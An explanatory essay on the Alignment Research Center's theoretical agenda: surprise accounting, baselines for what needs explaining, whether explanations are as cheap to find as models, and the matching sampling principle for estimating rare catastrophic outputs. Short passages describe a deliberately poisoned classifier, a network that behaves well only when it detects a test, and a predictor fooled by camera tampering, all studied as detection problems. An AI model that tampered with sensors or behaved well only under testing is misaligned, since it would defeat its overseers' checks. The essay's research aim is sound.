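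There is evidence that gradient descent produces roughly this distribution in small cases. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same data, stopping each as soon as it classified every training example correctly. They counted how often the copies produced each pattern of labels on a set of test examples. They then estimated how often each pattern would appear among random networks that fit the training data, using an approximation that is accurate for wide networks.

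The two sets of frequencies agreed well for several kinds of network and several variants of gradient descent, on tasks including recognising handwritten digits and classifying film reviews. Under random drawing, some patterns were hundreds of orders of magnitude more probable than others, and gradient descent nearly always found patterns from the tiny fraction with high probability. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards networks that generalise well comes mainly from the architecture, and that the choice of optimiser and its settings makes a smaller difference.

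If this held exactly for large networks, training would apply no selection beyond requiring low loss, and k would be 0 relative to this baseline. But the experiments can't establish that k is small. The transfer bound depends on the network whose probability training raises most relative to the baseline, and even a million runs are too few to measure patterns that appear once in a billion runs. The experiments also compared labels, whereas a verifier reads weights. Scherlis and Belrose think the exact version is probably false for real networks. In a simple model of a valley in the loss, they show that gradient descent concentrates the weights much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, which random drawing would not do. They find it more plausible that training ends in each low-loss region, taken as a whole, with probability proportional to its volume.

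By this standard, a network is surprising if it does something that most equally good networks do not. Scherlis and Belrose tested one such case with image classifiers. They trained a "poisoned" network with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. It still had low loss on the ordinary training images but generalised worse than a normally trained network. By the end of training, the region of weights that behaved like the poisoned network was smaller than the corresponding region for the normal network. This was true even when they measured behaviour on the ordinary training images, where the two networks performed indistinguishably. The result is encouraging for detecting networks that perform well for bad reasons.

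This baseline cannot be used to explain low loss, because every network in it has low loss by definition. If low loss were the property in the conjecture, V would have to accept every low-loss network and also reject 99% of the networks in the baseline, which is impossible. The baseline makes sense only for some further property, such as never producing a certain kind of harmful output.

### The same training with other seeds

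Another option is to compare a network with the others that the same training algorithm could have produced. The seed fixes every random choice in training, so each seed gives one network, and a random seed gives a random draw from this baseline. ARC's train-and-explain statement averages over seeds.

The transfer bound then works well. A network from a single run is a typical draw, so k = 0 and a failure rate of 1% over seeds remains 1%. Only the developer's choices after training add selection. Training eight networks and releasing the best one adds at most 3 bits.

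A network is surprising by this standard if its seed led to an unusual result, such as a flaw that only one training run in a million produces. If training makes every network behave well only when it detects a test, that behaviour is typical and therefore not surprising. Low loss isn't surprising either, as long as training reliably achieves it. The standard is also hard to apply to frontier models, because nobody can afford to train one a hundred times to find out what is typical.

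This baseline is therefore better for testing whether explanations are accurate on average than for deciding what needs explaining. It also allows explanations to include claims of luck that nobody could otherwise verify. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random networks until it finds one whose average output is, by chance, far from what its structure suggests. An algorithm with access to the search could flag the network as a fluke, but it would have no short proof, so the estimator would have to rely on the claim without one. ARC accepts this because it only needs the method to be accurate on average over seeds.

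An estimator that makes no assumptions about how the weights were chosen would need more time than sampling. Suppose that every setting of the weights gives a random yes-or-no function on N possible inputs, and someone picks the most lopsided of these functions. If the weights take |θ| bits to write down, there are 2^|θ| functions to choose from, and the average of the most lopsided one differs from one half by roughly √(|θ|/N). Sampling with m runs has an error of around 1/√m. If N is larger than m·|θ|, guessing one half is about as accurate as sampling. If N is smaller, the estimator can run the network on every input in at most m·|θ| runs. Either way, it can match sampling if it has |θ| times as long, which is 16 billion times as long for a network with a billion 16-bit weights. ARC mentions allowing this extra time to offset the selection of weights, but does not expect it to be practical.

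### A typical draw from a simple distribution

The baselines so far are all fixed before anyone looks at the network. Michael Winer of ARC describes an approach in which finding the right baseline is part of the explanation. The approach relies on two ideas from the theory of computation.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, whereas a million random bits typically have a complexity of about a million, because no program that outputs them is much shorter than the bits themselves. The time-bounded version counts only programs that finish within a given number of steps.

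Any surprising property of a network lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the weights take N bits and a fraction p of all possible settings have the property. A program could go through every setting, keep those with the property, and output the one at a given place in the list. Specifying the place takes only N − log₂(1/p) bits, and the rest of the program can be short if the property is easy to describe. But the program would have to test an astronomical number of networks and would contain no information about how any of them works. Without a time limit, a short description can do little more than restate the property.

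Complexity also counts both noise and structure. A million random bits have nearly the highest possible complexity, although "a million random bits" describes everything interesting about them. Sophistication is meant to measure only the structure. Informally, a string's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. For random bits, that set can be all strings of the same length, which a short program can specify, so their sophistication is very low.

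A trained network's weights may look extremely unusual as a draw from the initial distribution but be typical of some other distribution. If an estimator works for typical draws from that other distribution, it should also work for this network. Winer describes this as turning a worst-case problem into an average-case one. A network is surprising by this standard if it still does something that typical draws from the new distribution do not, and the remedy is to look for a better distribution.

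Winer's example is AlphaZero, which became extremely strong at board games by playing against itself, without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce AlphaZero's weights exactly. But this program would have to repeat all of the training, and reading it would not explain why the network plays well. Winer suggests, as a half-formed idea, that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last.

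ARC has described a simpler plan, which uses a single fast program as the explanation. It treats the network as a program θ, and calls a significantly shorter program an efficient compression of θ if it can rebuild θ in time proportional to θ's length and then run it. The plan has two steps:

1. Find an estimator that works without any explanation for all programs that have no efficient compression.
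2. For any other program, use an efficient compression as the explanation. The estimator checks that the compression really does rebuild θ, and then applies the method from step 1 to the compression.

The estimate should be accurate if the compression cannot be compressed further. The hope behind step 1 is that a method that works for random programs works for all incompressible ones, because any structure that could make its estimates wrong would also allow a shorter description. The time limit rules out AlphaZero's training program, which takes far longer to run than writing down the weights.

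A fast, short description may still be hard to find. A good random number generator can quickly expand a short seed into millions of bits that look random, and someone who sees only those bits has no practical way to recover the seed. ARC says it is unclear whether an algorithm that watches training would have time to find a suitable compression.

For an observer with limited computing power, then, it may be more useful to treat undetectable structure as noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines two quantities for a random source of data, given a limit T on computing time. Both come from the shortest description of the data that combines a model that runs within T with the remaining information needed to specify the data. The length of the model is the epiplexity, which measures the structure visible to such an observer. The length of the remaining information is the time-bounded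 entropy, which counts as random. These definitions show that the line between structure and noise can depend on T, but they don't provide a method for finding structure in a network's weights.

A rough version of this division might be enough for networks early in training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which studies multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, proposes treating partly trained weights as the sum of a structured component, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random one. The baseline would then be a random network with the structured component added. The paper leaves this idea to future work, so it is unknown whether such a split remains possible once training has changed the weights substantially.

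### How the baseline sets the size of the surprise

If the baseline can be part of the explanation, we need some way to stop people from choosing one that makes everything unsurprising. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to charge for the explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

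The first term counts the things in the explanation that had to turn out a certain way for no apparent reason. The second is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the behaviour given the explanation. Explanations with lower totals are better.

The post illustrates this with a small circuit that has eight input bits and always outputs TRUE. The circuit has two halves, each a tree of AND and OR gates with some NOT gates in between. Both halves read the same eight bits, and a final OR gate combines their results. ARC compares four explanations:

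| Explanation | Cost of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| The lower half is the exact negation of the upper half | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs has an even chance of giving TRUE, so specifying the outputs takes one bit per input. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the total to 256 × log₂(4/3) bits. The pattern of NOT gates barely helps by itself. But together with the fact that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other, it implies that one half always outputs TRUE when the other outputs FALSE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

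The surprise depends heavily on the baseline. The circuit's behaviour has 256 bits of surprise relative to a random function, but at most 23 bits relative to random circuits of the same shape, because at least one in 2^23 of them has the pattern that guarantees TRUE. The surprise is zero relative to circuits that always output TRUE. It is also zero relative to circuits built by ARC's method, because ARC chose the upper half at random and then added the negated copy and the OR gate.

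Under surprise accounting, an explanation can't eliminate surprise just by restating the result. Merely asserting that the circuit is one of those that always output TRUE amounts to asserting 256 separate results, which adds 256 bits of surprise unless something less surprising implies them. Similarly, calling a network a typical low-loss network would not help explain its low loss.

The number of bits needed to specify a piece of structure still depends on the choice of baseline. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit only if AND and OR were the only possibilities and equally likely. If the gate were equally likely to be any of the 16 functions of two bits, it would take 4 bits. The difference hardly matters for a circuit this small, but a network has billions of weights, and there is no obvious list of equally likely alternatives for each piece of structure.

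ARC also has a test for when to stop looking for a better explanation, which compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. In the example, the two match. Among random circuits of this shape, fixing the last gate, the seven gates of the lower half and the 15 places where a NOT gate could go takes 23 bits of selection.

To apply the same test to a trained network, we would need to know how many bits of selection training applied. It would help to estimate, as Scherlis and Belrose suggest, what share of initial weights leads to a given behaviour after training. Dividing this share by the probability of drawing the behaviour directly would show how strongly training favours it. They leave this to future work, and their existing method already struggles to measure that probability.

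## The argument that explanations cost no more to find than models

An explanation is of little use unless someone can find it with a feasible amount of computation. The conjecture gives no reason to expect this, so ARC needs a separate argument. Paul Christiano offered one in 2022, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* He divided ARC's plan into three tasks: defining explanations formally, finding them, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. He had some intuition for why the first and third should be possible, but no simple argument for the second, which he considered the plan's main technical risk.

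His case for optimism runs roughly as follows:

1. Given a formal definition of an explanation and an efficient way to check one, finding an explanation is a search with an objective that a computer can evaluate.
2. An explanation takes no more parameters to write down than the model it explains.
3. If exhaustive or random search can find the model, the same kind of search can find the explanation in no more time.
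4. Local search tries random small changes to the model and keeps those that lower the loss. The explanation can keep pace if, at every step, the change it needs is no larger than the change to the model.
5. Gradient descent is enough like local search for the same to hold.
6. So a developer can find the explanation alongside the model, at a similar cost.

Christiano does not accept step 2 in this form, and his revised version comes below. Step 1 depends on a definition that ARC still lacks, but it addresses the complaint that ARC's plan merely moves the whole difficulty of alignment into finding explanations. Christiano replies that people working on alignment usually struggle even to define what they want. He thinks reducing part of the problem to a well-posed search would be progress, even if the search turned out to be intractable.

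### Exhaustive and local search

Suppose a model takes u bits to write down and its explanation takes w bits. Exhaustive search tries at most 2^u models and 2^w explanations. If w = u, and checking an explanation takes about as long as measuring a model's loss, then finding both takes about twice as long as finding the model alone. But each extra bit doubles the number of candidate explanations, so if the explanation is 20 bits longer than the model, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 times as many explanations to try as models. Under the matching sampling principle, the explanation's length can be a constant multiple of the model's, which would be far too long for this argument. For a 1,000-bit model and a 2,000-bit explanation, there would be 2^1,000 times as many explanations to try as models.

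A search can stop at its first success, so length doesn't quite measure how hard a model or an explanation is to find. If one in 2^100 settings of a 1,000-bit model performs well, random search takes about 2^100 tries (100 bits of selection), not 2^1,000. An explanation of the same length might have 300 bits that all have to be right, and finding it would then take about 2^300 tries. Step 3 therefore requires that the explanation take no more bits of selection than the model, whatever their lengths.

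With local search, each update to the explanation must also be short enough to find in about as many tries as the model's update. If one random change in a thousand improves the model, a step takes about a thousand tries, which is enough to find a 10-bit update to the explanation. A 40-bit update would take about a trillion tries, and a step could require one even if the explanation's total length is limited. For example, changing one weight might connect a part of the network that previously had no effect on the output. An explanation that had ignored that part would then have to describe all of it, whereas one that had tracked the part as it formed would only have to add the connection.

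The stepwise claim thus seems to favour explanations that track everything a network has learned, including what it doesn't yet use. This fits ARC's current aims. In comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC wants an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding of a model's learned structure.

Nobody finds large networks by either method, however, so the argument's practical value depends on step 5. Christiano says only that gradient descent is more complicated to analyse, and that he finds it very plausible that an approach that can handle local search can also handle gradient descent.

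### Gliders

Christiano's counterexample to step 2 is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every time step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules fit into perhaps 200 bits. But some regularity in the grid's behaviour might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes about 250 bits to specify. There are about 10^15 (2^50) times as many patterns of that size as 200-bit sets of rules. The gap grows without limit as the patterns get larger, because the rules stay the same.

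Christiano's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) works through a simpler case. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. In the thought experiment, scientists who don't know the rules watch two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor detects a live cell on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, A would detect a live cell and B would detect one exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps. The observed rate is 0.01%, a hundred times higher.

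The scientists train a model that reproduces the readings. Christiano supposes the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps. If we treat the cells as independent, we predict no correlation between the sensors. We can improve on this by following a glider. Five particular cells all start alive with a probability of 0.1^5, or 0.001%, and a glider cycles through four shapes, so a suitable one starts at a given cell with a probability of about 0.004%. If nothing gets in its way, it passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. The new estimate is still too low, but it is 40 times the one that treats the cells as independent.

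The same reasoning applies to finding gliders. They can cause a noticeable correlation only because the grid is large enough for them to arise often by chance, about once in every 25,000 cells. Someone who uses as much computation to look through random cells as the model uses to simulate them will therefore find gliders as quickly as they arise in the simulation. Christiano concludes that even when an explanation is too large to learn by gradient descent alongside the model, a search that takes less computation than running the model once may still find it.

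Christiano therefore replaces step 2 with a looser bound, which he calls the key conjecture: finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. In 2022 he said only that it looked plausible to him and that ARC had found no clear counterexamples.

The repair works best for common causes. If a pattern turns up in one run in a billion, looking for it in this way takes about a billion runs, which is no better than waiting for its effects to appear in samples. ARC wants to estimate failures that are too rare to sample, so it would need to build explanations of rare events out of common parts, as in the earlier example of a failure that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions. (A network may also run searches of its own, and so produce structure that never appeared during training.)

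After coming across a glider, the explainer must also work out that it causes the correlation. A large random grid contains every small pattern many times over, so the glider is one of many candidates. The explainer could simulate each one on an empty grid for a hundred steps and see whether anything arrives at B. This takes little compute for gliders, which fit into a square of nine cells and so are among only 512 possible patterns. It would take far more for a 250-cell pattern, unless the explainer noticed that pattern in the model's own run.

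### When the objective is flat

Trying to build a glider one cell at a time shows how gradient descent can fail. If you remove any one of a glider's five cells, what remains either dies out or settles into something that doesn't travel. An explanation with four cells right therefore accounts for no more of the correlation than one with none, so the explainer has no signal that it is close.

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the explainer would need a graded score, such as the number of bits of surprise that remain. But that score may stay flat until the explanation is almost complete, or slope towards a worse explanation. Step 5 would then fail even though a short explanation existed and the model had trained without trouble.

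Learning a parity is the standard example of a problem with a short answer and no partial credit. The input is d random bits, and the label says whether the number of 1s among h hidden positions is odd. The learner has to find those positions. With d = 50 and h = 3, there are only 19,600 possibilities, so about 14 bits specify the answer. But a guess with two of the three positions right predicts the label exactly half the time, the same as a guess with none right. Whether the prediction is correct depends on the parity of the bits at positions that are in the guess or the answer but not both, and for random inputs that parity is equally likely to be odd or even.

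Gradient descent can nonetheless solve small cases. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 configurations of small networks on problems with up to 30 bits, where the answer depended on only two to four of them. For every combination of settings, they found a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. In most of these runs, the error barely changed for a long time, then fell suddenly.

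The evidence suggests that this is not a random search that eventually succeeds by chance, although it looks like one. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some of a million runs should have finished very early, but none did. The time to success also depended mostly on the initial weights, and hardly at all on which random examples the network saw.

Barak and colleagues trace the success to a weak signal in the gradient. With the bits coded as +1 and −1, the label is the product of the h hidden bits. For a neuron that weights every bit equally and fires when at least half of them are +1, the gradient for the weight on bit i depends on how the neuron's firing correlates with the label multiplied by bit i. If bit i is one of the hidden bits, multiplying by it removes it from the product, leaving a parity of h − 1 bits. Otherwise the result is a parity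 of h + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, at least when h is even, so gradient descent makes slightly larger updates to the weights on the hidden bits. The difference is about d^(−(h−1)/2), and detecting it takes on the order of d^(h−1) examples.

So an error curve that looks flat need not stop gradient descent. The researchers measured steady progress in how far the weights had moved, long before the error began to fall. But the number of training steps grew roughly as d to a power proportional to h, so each additional hidden bit multiplied the number of steps needed. The number of possible answers grows in much the same way. In these small cases, then, gradient descent is somewhat like an exhaustive search over short answers, which fits Christiano's argument quite well.

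Gradient descent does much worse on large parities. The parity of all d bits is trivial to describe, since "all of them" specifies the positions, so a search that tried short descriptions first would find it almost immediately. Yet Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that when gradient descent with small random perturbations trains ReLU networks with one hidden layer, it learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above some minimal size. Older results had shown only that every such algorithm fails on some parity, so a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits, might still have been easy to learn.

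The starting point also matters. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that gradient descent can learn the parity of all the bits from suitable initial weights, and that, under certain conditions, a network does not learn if its initial gradients are barely aligned with the target. Gradient descent therefore needs a useful gradient where it starts, and the length of the answer doesn't determine whether there is one.

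The size of a network doesn't determine whether it learns a task either. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports experiments in which small transformers, the type of network behind language models, had to output a parity without writing out intermediate steps. When training supplied only the final answer, accuracy was 66% on 8-bit inputs and 50% on longer ones. When training also supplied intermediate targets, the same kind of model reached at least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs and stayed at 50% in the other three.

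The 2026 paper *Learning through Internalization* proves a similar result for a hidden parity. A simplified one-layer transformer first learns to write out the steps of the calculation. Training then removes the steps one at a time until the model gives the answer directly. Learning to give the direct answer from the start is hard for methods that rely on noisy averages over the data, which researchers often use to model gradient descent.

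A developer could therefore use intermediate targets to train a network easily, and leave the explainer with a much harder search. If the explainer received only a score for its final estimate, it might face the same difficulty as the transformers trained only on the final answer. But it could use the same intermediate targets and inspect the weights as they change. In the experiments by Barak and colleagues, one can eventually tell from the weights which bits matter, so reading off the answer would take far less computation than the training did.

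Parities are thus consistent with the revised bound, but they undermine the inference from an explanation's size to the compute needed to find it by gradient descent. To defend step 5, ARC would have to show that whatever guides a network towards good weights also provides a usable signal for finding the explanation.

### Telling two mechanisms apart

Explanations still lack a formal definition, which makes it hard to look for counterexamples, so Christiano turned to a closely related question. Suppose an AI system predicts what a camera will show after each possible action. Some actions lead to footage of safe people because the people are safe, and others because someone has tampered with the camera. Christiano's "tractability of discrimination" is the conjecture that we can efficiently find an algorithm that tells these cases apart. An explanation specific enough to separate the two mechanisms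 would let us do this, but an algorithm might tell them apart without providing an explanation.

If this conjecture is false, the problem extends beyond ARC's search for explanations. Even a developer with perfect labels for every training example could not train a detector for tampering, because either no efficient detector would exist or gradient descent could not find one. If the conjecture is true, Christiano thinks a very similar argument will more likely than not show that explanations are tractable too.

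In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, he describes the hardest case he knows of, which comes from prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a random number a below n and computing the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes for every a, and most composite numbers soon fail as more values of a are tried. But the Carmichael numbers, which are composite, also pass for every a.

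The smallest Carmichael number is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat test because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560. A composite number is a Carmichael number when it has this property and no repeated prime factor. (ARC's post leaves out the second condition, without which 9 would qualify.) So a number can pass the test either because it is prime or because its prime factors meet these two conditions. Someone who has only the Fermat test can't tell which.

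The Rabin-Miller test can tell Carmichael numbers from primes because it also checks square roots of 1. If n is prime, the only numbers below n whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. For n = 561, 2^280 leaves remainder 1, but 2^140 leaves remainder 67. Since 67² also leaves remainder 1, and 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime. This also yields its factors, because 66 shares the factor 33 with 561 and 68 shares the factor 17. So once someone knows the method, explaining why a Carmichael number passes the Fermat test takes little computation.

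Christiano imagines that gradient descent has discovered the Fermat test and asks whether some automatic procedure could extend it to a reliable one. He wants the extension to add fewer parameters than the Fermat test contains. By the size argument, finding the extension should then be no harder than finding the original test. For instance, the extension might just specify which parts of the Fermat test to randomise. He finds this plausible for another test, a randomised version of the AKS test, which replaces *a* with an expression containing a variable. But he knows of no automatic procedure for producing such extensions, and he grants that even a short extension would not settle the matter, since one of the two learning problems might still be easier for gradient descent. The parity results show how large such a difference can be.

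The history of primality testing suggests that the demand is hard to meet. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they discovered good probabilistic tests in the 1970s. A general procedure for extending the Fermat test would have to rediscover what they had missed, without using any facts about numbers.

Christiano also knew of no behaviour that has two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart. This didn't reassure him much, because the general claim that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently covers every possible computation, and "distinct mechanisms" has no precise meaning yet. He gave perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

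### Christiano's two bets

In 2026 Christiano restated ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he believes is very likely. The second, which he calls much riskier, is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not too much harder than finding it. In *Returning to ARC* he puts the chance that this second bet is true at "less than 50-50". In ARC's more formal version of the second bet, an explaining algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm in comparable time. ARC notes that if the two took equally long, developers would pay twice as much as for training alone.

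The second bet is that the difficulty of explaining a program depends on the process that found it. When asked about chess programs, Christiano said that gradient descent should learn the explanation of a neural network that plays chess, but that people would have to write part of the explanation of a hand-coded program themselves. He conjectures that writing it would not be much harder than designing the program.

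His main evidence is the history of mathematics. Working by hand, mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds far more complex phenomena, and Christiano hopes that it could also find their explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. He calls this a bold hypothesis about scaling laws, meaning how the effort needed to find and explain phenomena grows with their complexity.

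The historical record seems much better evidence for the first bet than for the second. The fact that explanations eventually turned up is little evidence of how much work it took to find them, and the long wait for good primality tests suggests that it can take a lot. That comparison may be too harsh, since few people needed fast algorithms before computers existed. ARC also accepts heuristic arguments, which can be much easier to find than proofs. ARC points out that a simple heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture follows from the known density of primes and the presumption that they are otherwise independent.

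But even a long list of explanations that were easy to find would not establish a scaling law. That would require knowing whether the effort of explaining something grows faster than the effort of finding it, and nobody has measured either across the history of mathematics. The sample is also biased, because mathematicians tend to work on problems they hope to understand, whereas gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not it can be understood.

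Researchers' ability to train neural networks is so far well ahead of their ability to explain them. Christiano acknowledges that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and says that doing so for AlgZoo, its collection of very small models, would be a huge milestone. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training does.

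## A formal statement that pairs training with explaining

ARC's formal version of Christiano's second bet, the train-and-explain statement, builds on the matching sampling principle (MSP), which ARC published in November 2025. The MSP specifies how accurate an estimator should be when it has a suitable explanation of a network. The train-and-explain statement also requires an algorithm to produce that explanation in about the time training takes.

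Both came out of a plan for making AI catastrophes rarer. A developer would build a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or harmless (0). The developer would then search for the kinds of input that most often lead to outputs labeled 1, while training the model to produce fewer such outputs. Every step requires estimating the detector's average output, and random sampling is far too slow for this if catastrophes are rare.

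### The matching sampling principle

The principle uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | The architecture, meaning the network's layout without its weights. It can include the detector, as well as a generator that turns random bits into realistic inputs |
| θ | The weights, which take \|θ\| bits to write down |
| x | The input, a string of random bits |
| c | The context, a second string of random bits that determines which question the estimator has to answer |
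| π | The explanation |
| ε | The tolerance. A smaller ε demands a more accurate estimate but allows more time |
| G | The estimator for architecture M |

M and θ give a network M_θ that turns c and x into a number. For a given context c, μ(θ, c) is the average of that number over all inputs x, and v(θ, c) is its variance. Sampling estimates μ by running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is ε² · v. With ε = 0.01, for example, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and its typical error is 1% of the output's standard deviation.

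The MSP claims that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of |θ|. With this π, G must satisfy three conditions for every ε:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is at most a constant multiple of the time that sampling takes.
2. The average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(θ, c))² is at most ε² times the average over c of v(θ, c).
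3. G is mechanistic.

The third condition keeps the principle from being fully formal, because "mechanistic" has no exact definition. The tolerance ε is mostly a convenience, since one could fix it at 1 and have the architecture average m runs, which divides the variance by m. ARC regards this version as almost equivalent.

An example from ARC shows what belongs in the explanation and what the estimator should compute. A circuit takes 100-bit inputs and outputs 1 on about 49% of them, whereas a crude argument gives 50%. With 2^100 inputs, chance could not plausibly produce so large a gap, and sampling would detect it in about 10,000 runs. Suppose, though, that only the first 10 bits affect the output. Then there are only 1,024 distinct cases, and 49% is unremarkable, as it would be for heads in 1,024 coin flips. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter,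 and the estimator should compute the 49% by running the 1,024 cases.

If the estimator has time for only 512 runs, it assumes that half of the remaining cases give 1. If the outputs behave like coin flips, its expected squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's. Its advantage is smallest at this number of runs, because with fewer runs guessing one half is already better than using a small sample, and with more runs few cases remain unknown. ARC aims in general only to match sampling because the remaining cases can be unstructured like this.

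Christiano thinks this division of labour also answers a complaint in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that an explanation of limited size must choose what to explain. In a 2026 comment there, he describes a family of estimators with different computing budgets that all use the same explanation. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would also have roughly a trillion parameters, and it would cover all the structure the network had learned. The estimator would handle the endless unstructured details, capturing more of them as its budget grows.

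Matching the accuracy of sampling is easy when an event is rare. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an explainer that Wilson Wu of ARC reviewed, points out that an estimator that always answers zero is already very accurate in that case. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, the answer zero has a squared error of 10^(−12), while sampling with m runs has a squared error of about 10^(−6)/m. Zero therefore satisfies the accuracy condition at every budget up to about a million runs. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every possible network will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit, but the matching principle itself doesn't guarantee this.

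### Why the explanation must serve many contexts

ARC's first version of the principle had no context, and it failed because π could simply be the answer. If the network's average output is 0.42, the explanation "0.42" is short, and G can copy it immediately with zero error.

The context prevents this because the explanation depends only on θ, so it cannot be tailored to the particular context G receives. G must be accurate on average over random contexts, and a table of answers for every context would usually be too long. A 100-bit context, for instance, has about 10^30 possible values, whereas a network with a billion 16-bit weights takes only 1.6 × 10^10 bits to write down.

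This defence works only if there are far more contexts than bits in θ. With a 20-bit context, a table of 16-bit answers would take about 17 million bits and would easily fit within the length limit for the same network. Only the informal requirement that G be mechanistic would then rule the table out. The principle covers every architecture, including those with short contexts or none, so that requirement matters more than it may seem.

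ARC averages over contexts because requiring accuracy in every context would be too strong. An architecture could treat c as a computer program and run it on x. The explanation can't depend on c, so to be accurate in every context, G would have to predict the average output of even the most inscrutable program, with no advice about it.

The error on a particular question can be much larger than the average. If c has n bits, the squared error in any one context could be up to 2^n times the average. Christiano similarly allows in his comment that a very specific question of n bits may need another n bits of advice. A developer who worries about one situation, such as the model having access to its own weights, is asking a specific question.

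In the most general case, θ is itself a program, which the architecture runs for at most a million steps. A single estimator would then have to work for every program, given a suitable explanation of it. ARC notes that such an estimator would also settle the principle for every other architecture, since a program can simulate any network with only a fixed amount of extra code.

### Adding the training algorithm

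The MSP is only the claim that a good explanation exists. The train-and-explain statement also requires an algorithm that produces it. The training algorithm T turns a seed s, which contains all the random choices made during training, into weights T(s). The explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation E(s). Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of the training.

The statement is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E with

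Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

For every ε, G must again be mechanistic and run in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²). The accuracy condition now averages over seeds as well as contexts:

average over c and s of (G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − μ(T(s), c))² ≤ ε² · average over c and s of v(T(s), c).

ARC pictures E running in parallel with T and building up the explanation as T builds up structure in the weights. The previous section's argument about how much computation search takes gives a reason to expect E to keep pace. In the simplest case, T returns random weights, so E has no time for interesting computation, and π can be empty. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares handling such networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would extend the method to trained networks, and he expects it to be much more difficult.

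If T and E have unlimited time and π keeps the MSP's length limit, the statement becomes the MSP again. T can then search for the weights that G handles worst, so G has to work for every θ, and E can search for the explanation that helps G most, so a good one only has to exist. ARC's wording of the train-and-explain statement has no length limit, and without one, an unlimited E could write out the answer for every context.

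With a realistic T, the context is still necessary. A training run of 10^26 operations uses as much computation as 10^14 runs of a network that takes 10^12 operations per run. Without contexts, an E allowed that much computation could sample the finished network trillions of times and report the average.

Averaging over seeds weakens the guarantee for any single network. A developer usually trains one large model from one seed. If the average squared error over seeds is within the bound, at most 1% of seeds can have a squared error more than 100 times the bound, but the developer can't tell whether their seed is one of them.

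ARC has since stated the idea more broadly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the training trajectory or to whatever process selected the parameters. The intuition is that checking blindly should never work better than choosing deliberately what to check. ARC calls the conjecture bold because it would imply that we can estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

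### An explainer for each training algorithm

In the train-and-explain statement, the estimator G comes before the training algorithm T, so one estimator per architecture must work with every training algorithm, and every explainer must produce explanations in a format that this estimator accepts. The explainer E comes after T, so it may be tailored to T.

ARC doesn't discuss what this order implies, but it seems the statement could be true, with an explainer for every training algorithm, even if there were no general method for building explainers. A stronger statement would put E before T and require a single explainer that produces an explanation from any training algorithm's code and seed.

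In the extreme case, the order allows E to be tailored to a single network. If T ignores its seed and always prints the same network, E can ignore the seed too and print an explanation that its programmer wrote into the code. E meets the time limit only because the limit doesn't count the work of finding the explanation.

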